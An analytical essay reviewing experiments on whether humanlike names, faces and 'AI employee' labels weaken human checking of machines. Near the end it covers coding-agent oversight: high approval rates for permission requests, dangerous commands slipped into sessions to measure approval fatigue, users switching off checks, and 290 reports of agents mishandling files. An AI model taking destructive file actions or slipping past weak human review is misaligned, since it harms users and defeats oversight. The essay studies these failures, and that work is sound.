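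One obvious reason is the students' experience before the robot first missed a defect. Those checking the robot's work had spent about an hour finding nothing it had overlooked, while those working alone had been finding defects all along. After a long run of correct packets, the manager is in the same position as the students who checked the robot's work, whatever her firm calls the software.

Cymek and colleagues were looking for social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Their experiment can't separate loafing from ordinary complacency, because no group saw the same red marks from plain software. It also can't show the effect of humanlike design, because Panda was a mechanical arm and the groups differed in whether it inspected before they did.

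A human partner can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person's work was almost error-free, the second person checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

In an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls. Those who shared the task with a robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags, and as accurately, as they did alone. However, filling a bag leaves little room for inattention, and nobody had to look for the robot's mistakes.

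### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) came close to isolating the effect of humanlike design, using 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. The experimenter read nearly the same script aloud to the second group, so both self-driving groups heard similar information.

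Each person drove two courses of about six minutes each. Near the end of the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable, and only one person avoided it. In the table, trust, calmness and blame are standardised scores, where zero is roughly the average for everyone in the experiment.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
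|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a humanlike mind in the car (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness during the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame of the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The name and voice made people see more of a mind in the car. They also raised the paper's overall trust score, which is the result later writers usually remember. That score has ten parts, eight questions about trust and two physical signs of calmness in the crash (a smaller rise in heart rate and a less startled appearance). On the questions alone, the difference between Iris and the unnamed car could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The two signs of calmness make up nearly half of the difference in the overall score.

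The experiment's closest measure of checking is how long people looked away from the road, not how calm they stayed in a crash. Drivers of the automated car looked away for about ten seconds in all, whether or not it had Iris's name and voice. People who steered for themselves hardly looked away at all. So in this experiment the automation accounts for the loss of attention, and the human features didn't add to it.

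That null result is limited because all the drivers paid close attention, perhaps because the drive was short and new to them. If the humanlike car made them slightly less careful, the effect would have been hard to detect. The same voice might have more effect on a daily commute. The crash also did not test oversight, because even a perfectly attentive driver could not have prevented it.

Waytz and colleagues found that people blamed Iris and its makers less than they blamed the unnamed car and its makers (p = 0.03). This seems to contradict the written scenarios, in which a name or a humanlike label raised blame of the machine. The results probably differ because the other driver had clearly caused the accident, and in such a case people are less inclined to blame a car that seems thoughtful and competent. Waytz and colleagues say that their design cannot show what would happen after an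 accident that was the participants' own fault. The blame score also leaves out how responsible the drivers felt. Heath Ledger's mismatched invoice is a different kind of failure, because the machine made the mistake and the manager had the chance to catch it.

### After the machine gets something wrong

Operators should check a machine more closely after seeing it fail. Humanlike design would be a problem if it stopped them from doing so, even if it made no difference to their checking while the machine worked well.

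de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, tested this in three experiments. People received advice from a computer, an avatar (an animated character) or a human, and the advice slowly became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which the researchers call "trust resilience", and the effect was larger when people were more uncertain. When the advisers also made humanlike attempts to repair trust, most of the differences between them disappeared.

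Resilient trust may help a product that people would otherwise abandon after one mistake, but it is a problem for oversight if the adviser really has got worse. The disappearance of the differences isn't necessarily reassuring. If an apology lets a plain computer keep people's trust as well as an avatar does, then wording such as "Sorry! That's on me" could delay a manager's suspicions even if the system has no face or human name.

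Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) later tried to repeat the finding in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, with little success. They had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, a person guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. Everyone received recommendations from four advisers: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct recommendations fell in steps from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust fell somewhat differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

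An adviser that is always wrong is unusually easy to judge, so people may give up on it whatever it looks like. A good impression could survive much more easily when a machine fails on only one packet in two hundred. But together, the two sets of experiments don't support a general rule that people forgive humanlike machines.

A humanlike design may even make people more wary of industrial robots. In 2021, Linda Onnasch and Clara Hildebrandt compared humanlike and plain designs for a robot that worked alongside people. Participants judged the humanlike version less reliable, and their trust, as shown in their behaviour, fell more steeply after it failed. One explanation is that people on a factory floor want a tool, and a face makes the robot look less like one. That isn't a problem for a vocabulary tutor or a chatty office agent, so the effect of a human feature may depend on whether it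 suits the job.

### Faces and eyes on working robots

Onnasch and Hildebrandt also tracked where people looked. The humanlike design drew their attention away from the parts of the scene that mattered for the task. This is the clearest evidence that a humanlike feature can harm monitoring. The explanation is distraction rather than a weaker sense of responsibility, since a face attracts the eye and people looking at it aren't watching what the robot's arm is doing.

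The harm probably depends on whether the eyes give the operator useful information. An operator can glance at a robot's face to predict its next movement if it looks towards the place where its arm is about to move, but not if its eyes wander regardless of the arm. A software agent's portrait is closer to the second case, since Heath Ledger's picture would not help the manager notice the difference between $84,000 and $48,000.

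The BIAL Foundation's *Do eyes on robots matter?* describes an experiment by Artur Pilacinski in which people reported marginally more trust in robots with eyes but finished the shared task faster with robots that had none. The foundation, which funded the work, takes this as a sign that people cooperated more comfortably with the eyeless robots. But people could equally have finished faster because they checked less, so the result is hard to use as evidence about oversight either way.

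Two other tests of appearance found no effect. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people worked with either a mechanical or a humanlike robot in a virtual assembly game. Trust grew in both groups as they played, but typical ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

The other test is more relevant because it measured whether people accepted false information. In the two experiments of *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot, that got some of the details wrong. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. The researchers included the blend because almost-human faces tend to make people uneasy. The robot's appearance did not change how much the false details misled people, even when the researchers drew attention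 to how much people trusted the robot.

This experiment tests the worry about humanlike design almost directly, and the results don't support it. It also shows why trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, since people who dislike or distrust a robot may still absorb what it tells them. But the participants were trying to remember a video and had no document to check, such as a purchase order, so the experiment can't show whether a human face would have made them less likely to check.

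The broadest evidence on robots is similar. It comes from a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, which combined 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. Human features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The meta-analysis found no positive effect on task performance. That result averages many kinds of tasks, few of which resemble supervision, so it can't rule out a harmful effect on checking. It does show that human features can improve how people see a robot without improving how well they work with it.

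### Chatbots that talk like people

An agent like Heath Ledger has no body, so experiments with chatbots are closer to its case. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* distinguishes two ways humanlike cues might work. Names and pictures are simple signals that shape how a chatbot feels to people, while its style of talking engages more systematic thinking. The agent's name and the friendly tone of its memos might therefore affect the manager differently. A job title differs from both because it tells the manager how the work is organised as well as who supposedly did it.

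Making an AI system seem more human doesn't reliably make people trust it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) first identified what leads users to see an AI system as humanlike, then built those features into a chatbot, varying its design and its sociability in conversation. These changes made people see the chatbot as more human, but they affected trust and engagement only in certain groups of users.

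The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a trust game played for money, in which a player decides how much to hand over to a partner who may give some back. The game improves on a questionnaire because players can lose money if they misjudge their partner. But it still measures willingness to take a risk on a partner, and a manager might take that risk while checking every document she receives.

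Oversight depends on how people respond when the machine is wrong, and results that combine its right and wrong answers can hide this. Suppose Heath Ledger makes the correct recommendation on 95 packets out of 100. A manager who approves every recommendation unread makes 95 correct decisions. Another manager opens every packet, catches all five errors and mistakenly overrules six good recommendations, so she makes 94. The first manager has slightly higher overall accuracy, even though she approved all five bad payments.

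*The Decision to Verify* (2026), on how people rely on chatbots when they search for information, avoids this by separating cases where the chatbot's first answer was correct from cases where it was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to end up with the right answer when the first answer was correct, and less likely to when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots also went with lower accuracy when the first answer was wrong, which suggests that experience may not make users more careful. Scepticism and digital literacy helped.

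Chatbot users, at least, do seem more likely to accept wrong answers if they trust the chatbot more. This is one of the better reasons to worry about design features that raise trust. But people who trust chatbots may differ from sceptics in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that making a chatbot friendlier would lead a sceptic to accept its mistakes.

In Gall and Stanton's aircraft task, people accepted recommendations somewhat more readily from humanlike teammates than from machinelike ones, which comes nearer to showing that design affects behaviour. However, the published comparison combines good and bad recommendations. If people accepted more of the good advice as well as the bad, the humanlike teammates may have helped them. Separating acceptance of good advice from acceptance of bad advice requires planted errors, as in the document review that Wiles and colleagues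 gave to managers.

### A robot that watches the person

Some experiments have found that a humanoid robot makes people more attentive. Most of them use the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. People are slower when the word spells a different colour, such as "green" in red ink, because they can't help reading it. This delay, called Stroop interference, is smaller in people who are better at keeping their attention on the ink.

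Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance*, combined 33 studies and found that people tended to show less interference on the Stroop task when somebody else was present than when they worked alone. The reduction was larger when the other person was paying attention to them.

Nicolas Spatola and colleagues asked whether a robot could do the same. Houser (2018) reports in *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* that 58 young adults did the task alone and then again, either alone or with a humanoid robot in the room. Some had met a pleasant robot and others an unpleasant one. The robot watched them for more than half of the second round. Inverse's *Early Evidence Suggests Robots Would Make Mean, Effective Teachers* reports that only the people with the unpleasant robot improved significantly.

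That experiment varied whether a robot was present and how it behaved toward people, but not how humanlike it looked. It was also small, with 58 people in three groups. The difference between the robots suggests that people were responding to something like a threat. If so, a friendly agent with a pleasant name would be the wrong design for keeping people alert.

Another experiment, with 118 young adults, tested the effect of humanlikeness more directly. Everyone did the Stroop task twice, with a short break in between. During the break, one group chatted with a humanoid robot about a metre tall, while a hidden operator controlled its speech and gestures. A second group only gave their opinion of the same robot's appearance while it stood passively. A third group saw no robot and described a picture of a landscape. In the second round, the robot turned its head to watch people in the first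 two groups 60% of the time.

Stroop interference fell significantly only among those who had chatted with the robot. For the others, having it in the room made no difference compared with being alone. In a separate test with 35 people, those who had talked to the robot saw it as warmer and less mechanical than those who had only looked at it. The robot's body was identical in both groups, but it improved people's attention only when it seemed more human. This is the best evidence against the idea that humanlike machines make people careless.

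The Stroop task is still very different from checking a machine's work. People do their own job, one word at a time, and see the next word immediately. They have no reliable partner to depend on, no long wait for a rare error and no temptation to let someone else do the checking. A humanlike presence could improve people's attention to their own task and still encourage them to leave the machine's work unchecked.

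The effect on attention isn't consistent either. Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues reported in *The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance* that a humanoid's presence harmed performance on an attention task. In another experiment, an active, moving robot made people faster, especially when the task was easy, but somewhat less accurate, which would be a bad tradeoff for someone approving payments.

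How human the partner looks may not matter much in these tasks. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* (Cavicchi, Abubshait et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which people shared a button-pressing task with a virtual hand, either human or robotic. The location of each signal could interfere with people's responses, and did so about equally with either hand. Cavicchi and colleagues think that people keep the partner's part of the task in mind as well as their own, so sharing the task does not lighten the mental load.

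Intervening is a separate skill from noticing that something is wrong, and a robot partner may interfere with it less than a human one. In one experiment that Cavicchi and colleagues describe, people had to open a bottle but hold back if they heard a sound. They were slower to stop when another person held the bottle than when a clamp did, perhaps because they were also tracking that person's actions. *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* reports that a humanoid robot did not interfere with stopping as human partners did, and that people stopped better when they perceived the robot as monitoring them. Stopping one's own hand is much simpler than halting a payment that software has prepared, but it is the closest these experiments come to measuring how fast an operator can intervene.

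Being watched seems to explain the benefits better than a human appearance does. But the manager's job is normally to watch the agent, and even an agent that seemed to watch her might not help. In Garcia-Marques and Fernandes' meta-analysis, an attentive audience helped people concentrate, but an audience evaluating them had no effect.

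## A randomised experiment with managers reviewing an "AI employee's" work

Most experiments on this question have used students, games or imagined jobs. Wiles and colleagues gave working managers documents like those they review in their own jobs, with errors planted in them. The managers saw the same drafts but read different accounts of who had written them. This experiment is the most similar to the payments case.

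The managers worked in human resources or finance at private firms and reviewed such documents at least four times a year. In the first session, 1,261 of them answered a survey about AI at their firm and checked one short document, which gave the researchers a baseline measure of skill. About a week later, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

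Each manager then had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. One group of 261 managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", and 278 read that they came from a human employee called Alex. ALEX-3 and Alex both reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart.

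ALEX-3 had no face or voice, and the introduction explicitly identified it as a generative AI system. Its only human features were a name and a place in the team, so the experiment tests role framing much more than appearance.

### Scoring a review

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors. A manager flags 10 passages, and 7 of them really are errors. Her precision, the share of her flags that are right, is 7/10, or 0.70. Her recall, the share of the errors that she caught, is 7/20, or 0.35. The F1 score combines the two:

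F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.35 / 1.05 = 0.47

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a manager can't get a high score by flagging everything. If she flagged 200 passages, including all 20 errors, her recall would be 1, but her precision would be 0.10 and her F1 would be 0.18.

Recall matters more than precision in the payments case, because a missed error can cost $36,000 while a false alarm takes the manager a few minutes to check. Wiles and colleagues use F1 as their main measure but also report precision and recall.

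The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes when this was free. In a second version, managers who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Just under half of managers still asked for another review. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the firm's leadership and "other".

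### No average effect

Calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts had an average F1 of 0.48 and caught 41% of the errors. Average F1 was 0.003 lower when the drafter was presented as ALEX-3, the AI employee (95% interval from about 0.04 lower to 0.03 higher). The interval therefore excludes a relative fall in average F1 of more than about 8%.

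Accountability hardly changed either. Managers assigned themselves 59 of the 100 points when the drafter was a tool and 1.5 fewer when it was ALEX-3. The AI system's share rose by 3.1 points from 13.7, but this increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Managers missed more than half of the errors regardless of the label. The time limit probably explains some of these misses, but they are a much larger problem than any average difference between the labels.

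### Firms with AI agents on the chart

In the first survey, 31% of managers said their firm's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In Wiles and colleagues' account, the label should matter mainly for managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart. The table shows the effect of saying "AI employee" instead of "AI tool".

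| Measure | Tool average, all managers | Effect, all managers | Tool average, firms with agents on the chart | Effect in those firms | Effect in other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
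| Accountability kept by the manager | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9 | +0.5 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 | +2 |

In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers caught about six of every 20 errors when the drafter was ALEX-3, the "AI employee", and about seven when it was an AI tool. F1 scores were roughly 16% below the tool average, and requests for review rose 44%. These two percentages became the paper's best-known findings.

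The null average is consistent with them. If the label lowered F1 by 6.9 points for 23% of managers and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, too little to detect reliably in an experiment of this size. The small gain in the other firms, which could easily be chance, brings the average even closer to zero.

### Is the subgroup result real?

The paper does not give the subgroup's size. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 of them were in each label group. Based on the published standard errors, the true fall in F1 in these firms could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points.

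Claiming that the label works differently in these firms requires comparing its effect there with its effect elsewhere. That comparison gives p-values of about 0.03 for F1, 0.004 for requests for review, 0.06 for the manager's own accountability and 0.07 for the AI system's. The last two are significant only at the looser 10% level. A standard correction for testing four outcomes lowers the 5% threshold to 1.25%, and only the result for requests for review would then be significant.

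Subgroup findings are more convincing when the researchers named the subgroup beforehand, because almost any dataset contains some group with a striking result. The experiment's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates from the week the experiment began. It lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes, and mentions neither organisation charts nor accountability. Both may be in the full analysis plan, which is not public.

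The registration does support the study's credibility in some ways. The researchers planned for about 790 usable responses and got 813, so they don't seem to have stopped early when the results looked good. They also asked about organisation charts before anyone read about ALEX-3, so the label can't have influenced who was in the subgroup.

But the managers in that subgroup differ from the others in more than their firms' charts. About 31% of them worked in firms with over 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others, and they were less senior. More of them said that their firm presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and as a teammate (51% against 24%), but more also said that it discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages. Or some of these managers may tend to answer yes to survey questions, in which case that tendency partly determined who ended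 up in the subgroup.

The researchers assigned the labels at random within each kind of firm, so these differences don't explain the fall in F1, but they make it hard to conclude that the chart caused it.

Wiles and colleagues addressed part of this objection by looking for the same pattern among managers who use AI every day, managers in the technology industry and managers in firms with more than 1,000 employees. None of these groups showed it, which makes enthusiasm for AI, industry and firm size less likely explanations. However, they tested each alternative separately, not in the same model as the chart, and did not test seniority.

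In the check on firm size, the AI employee label raised the AI system's share of accountability by 5.5 points (p = 0.006) in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, but it changed neither F1 nor requests for review. This is another subgroup result and deserves the same suspicion as the first. Taken at face value, it fits poorly with the theory, because it means that managers can shift responsibility onto an AI agent and still check its work as well as before.

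The experiment measured accountability and checking in the same people, so it could have tested that link directly. But Wiles and colleagues do not report whether the managers who kept less accountability also caught fewer errors. Managers also divided the points after their review, so the larger share they gave ALEX-3 may partly be an excuse.

### What else the wording changed

The introductions differed in several ways besides the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "used an AI tool" to draft the budgets and had only recently started using it. Those in the ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts and had joined their team six months earlier.

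So the first group was checking its own work, done with a new and unproven program, while the second was checking the work of a subordinate it had supposedly worked with for six months. People have good reason to be more careful with new software than with a familiar system, and to take more responsibility for a draft they produced themselves. Either difference could have produced some of the result even if ALEX-3 had been called "the budget program".

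Wiles and colleagues chose this wording because their theory is about the change from using a tool to supervising a producer. Testing the full description may be relevant for a firm deciding whether to put an agent on its organisation chart, but it is less useful for finding out what a name or a job title does by itself. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could tell both groups that a system had drafted their team's budgets for six months, and call it an employee in only one group.

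Alex, the human drafter, had also spent six months on the team, reported to the manager and written the drafts himself. Managers still didn't miss more of his errors than the tool's, which suggests that those details alone don't make people careless. In firms with AI agents on the chart, the estimated F1 was about 5 points higher with Alex than with the tool, and requests for costly review were about 14 points lower. However, the introduction called Alex "a recent hire", which may have prompted some extra care.

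In those firms, the "AI employee" label doesn't seem to have made managers treat software as they treat a person. This fits the accountability theory better than the "computers are social actors" theory.

The paper's formal comparison with the human employee, Alex, is the same test as its comparison with the tool. Wiles and colleagues reran their analysis with Alex instead of the tool as the reference, and found the same differences between the two kinds of firm. Their model sets the gap between Alex and the tool to be the same in both kinds of firm, so changing the reference cannot change those differences. The key F1 figure is −0.084 both times, with the same standard error.

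The accountability results are also hard to compare across groups, because the list had no entry for Alex. Managers who wanted to hold Alex accountable probably gave the points to "my team", whose share was 12 points higher with Alex than with the tool. The managers' own share was 3.4 points lower with Alex, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Asking for a second reviewer

Wiles and colleagues interpret the extra requests for review as a sign of weaker oversight. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says these managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". Her co-author Matthew Kropp says in Rogelberg's (2026) *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that people are "passing the buck" and creating work for someone else.

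But the experiment's rules rewarded anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors for making a request. In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers caught on average 37% of the errors with the tool and about 30% with ALEX-3. Both averages were below half, so making a request was the right choice for a typical manager in either group.

An analysis in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Wiles and colleagues counted a manager's decision as matching her performance if she asked for review after doing badly or declined it after doing well. In firms with AI agents on the chart, the AI employee label raised the share of matching decisions by about 17 percentage points. The difference from other firms was significant (p = 0.03).

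That doesn't necessarily mean the managers knew they had done badly. The label did not reliably improve the match between their decisions and their own assessment of their performance. Most of them probably caught fewer than half of the errors, so more requests would have produced more matches even if the managers had asked at random.

A request for review can help or hurt the firm, depending on who answers it. If a careful colleague opens the purchase order and finds the $48,000, forwarding Heath Ledger's packet saves the firm $36,000. If the colleague assumes the manager has already checked it, the extra signature only adds delay. The experiment included no second reviewer, so it can't show which outcome is more likely. The paper's statistically strongest result is therefore the least informative about whether oversight got worse.

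The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that may have hidden some effects. The managers knew they were looking for errors, the documents contained many, and none of the managers had any real experience of ALEX-3. The manager in the payments case sees hundreds of correct packets for each bad one. A name that makes no difference in a 20-minute search might matter more, or less, after months of reviewing mostly correct work.

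### How the press reported it

Many readers will know this experiment for the finding that managers caught 18% fewer errors. BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives that figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers, along with the shifts of 9 and 8 points in accountability, but omits the null average and the subgroup. Three of the paper's four authors work at BCG's research institute.

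The shifts of 9 and 8 points are for firms with AI agents on the chart. The 18% figure does not appear in the paper's March version, but it is close to the 19% fall in errors caught in those firms (a drop of 7.1 points from 37%). For all managers, the fall is under 1%.

Other accounts repeat the omission. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports the 18% without saying which managers it applies to. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that managers missed errors caught by others who were told a human had done the work. This is true of the subgroup, but across all managers the average F1 scores for ALEX-3 and Alex were almost identical. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applies the 16% and 44% to managers in general. It also reports the 23% of managers whose firms list agents on a chart as 23% of firms, which is a different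 quantity because large firms employ more managers and several respondents could work for the same firm.

Two accounts describe the results better. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, first reports that the differences among the groups were statistically insignificant, then describes the subgroup. HRD says that for most managers the label "barely" changed anything. It also describes a July 2026 version of the paper with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and gives the same 16% fall for the same subgroup. The March version is marked "preliminary".

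In the March version, randomly assigning the "AI employee" label had no detectable effect on managers' worry about job security, which about a fifth reported regardless of the label. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group worried 7% more about losing their jobs and had 10% less trust in how their firm would use AI, but in the March version the link between such worries and how a firm talks about AI is a correlation from the first survey. The randomly assigned label also did not make managers keener to adopt AI, although firms often use it for that purpose. About 90% already wanted to adopt AI, so there was little room for an increase.

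### Advice to firms

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms name a person who is accountable for each AI agent, set minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and design requests for further review so that they add to careful checking instead of replacing it. They do not tell firms to take AI agents off their organisation charts. Kropp similarly tells Rogelberg that a firm may give its AI systems names, but should expect people's behaviour to change and manage that change.

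This advice is sensible whether or not the subgroup result holds up, because managers missed most of the errors under every label, but the experiment didn't test any of it. Naming an owner, in particular, may not be enough. Managers in the ALEX-3 group had already read that the agent was their direct report, which made them its supervisor, yet those in firms with agents on the chart still kept less of the accountability. In HRD, Wiles goes further and says the owner of an agent should be "the one who's held responsible" when it does something wrong. The manager in the payments case would then know, before she clicks "approve", that the firm will ask her, not the agent, why nobody opened the purchase order.

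## What interviews, usage records and incidents show

Unlike the managers in the 20-minute experiment, people who supervise AI agents at work do it for months, and most of what they check is fine. Researchers have interviewed some of them, and at least one software firm has published records of what its users approve. Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who started using agents early.

The interviews, usage records and incidents include no comparison between a humanlike agent and a plain one. They can show how closely people check an agent's work and what reasons they give, but they can't directly show the effect of giving the agent a name or job title.

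### How people decide what to check

*Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, both students and working professionals, with an average age of about 28. The interviewers asked them to recall times when they had accepted the AI's output without evaluating it carefully.

*Looks Fine to Me* reports that people weighed the stakes and the time they had when deciding how much to check, and that they checked less as the AI kept succeeding. One participant's description fits automation complacency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

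Some of these lapses were deliberate, and one person described the problem as one of discipline, not awareness. Other people noticed their lapses only later. One said that when busy they "might not even realize" what they were doing, and another noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews will always miss some lapses, because people can report only the ones they noticed. For example, a manager who approved the wrong invoice and never heard about the $36,000 would tell an interviewer that her checking was fine.

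Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers put effort in before the agent started, by setting limits and agreeing on a plan, and again after it finished, by reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed, many of them relied on rules of thumb:

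- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

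A few were much stricter. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. That fits the accountability theory, though it is one person's account.

Another developer explained why reviewing an agent's code is slow: "It's not your code you're reviewing, it's somebody else's." Wiles and colleagues expected the "AI employee" label to make people feel they were supervising someone else's work. These developers seem to have felt this with ordinary coding tools that nobody had listed on an organisation chart. If so, the feeling may come from the fact that the agent wrote the code, and a job title may add little to it.

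*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely people scrutinised an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

All these reasons concern the work or the person's experience with the agent. None concerns the agent's name or friendly manner, but this is weak evidence that such things don't matter, because the interviews weren't about design and people who don't notice their own lapses are unlikely to notice that a pleasant tone caused one.

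### An error hidden in a refund

In the second part of *Looks Fine to Me*, the same research team watched people make these mistakes. Thirty-six participants with some knowledge of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks on two, and contained an error but passed the checks on the other two. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

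One of the hidden errors was in code that was supposed to total a member's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

People fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but only about half of the 71 cases included a check that could have exposed the error. In five cases, someone obtained evidence of the error but misread it.

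Participants' confidence did not predict their success. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed or failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent longer on the successful cases, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

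People seemed more alert to errors after an obvious failure, but not for long. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The agent looked and talked the same way in every task, so its design can't explain why the same person caught one error and missed another. The design could still have raised or lowered everyone's results. The researchers didn't ask who felt responsible for the code, so the experiment can't test the link between feeling responsible and checking.

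### How often people say yes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file when it is in its normal manual setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%.

Approval rates this high don't prove that operators are careless. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, an operator who reads every request and judges them all correctly will approve 99%. To find out whether operators are paying attention, researchers have to slip in a request that nobody should approve.

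Anthropic paid for a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text contained enough information to recognise most of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

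This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue, but I have some reservations about it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Those who saw 50 requests may have been people who click quickly, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% is partly because slower testers were no longer included. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product, which now uses the classifier instead of asking the user each time.

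The company's records also show that users reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The agent has the same human first name and writing style in both cases. So a humanlike agent doesn't make people approve everything, and something else must explain the difference. Presumably it is partly that a plan gives people more to disagree with.

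About 62% of users have at some time switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In the pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users of AI agents reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study of usage, new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text as reposted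 in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have stopped approving each step and started stepping in when something looked wrong, though the records don't show whether they did so at the right moments.

Even a careful user sometimes can't judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the action would do (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

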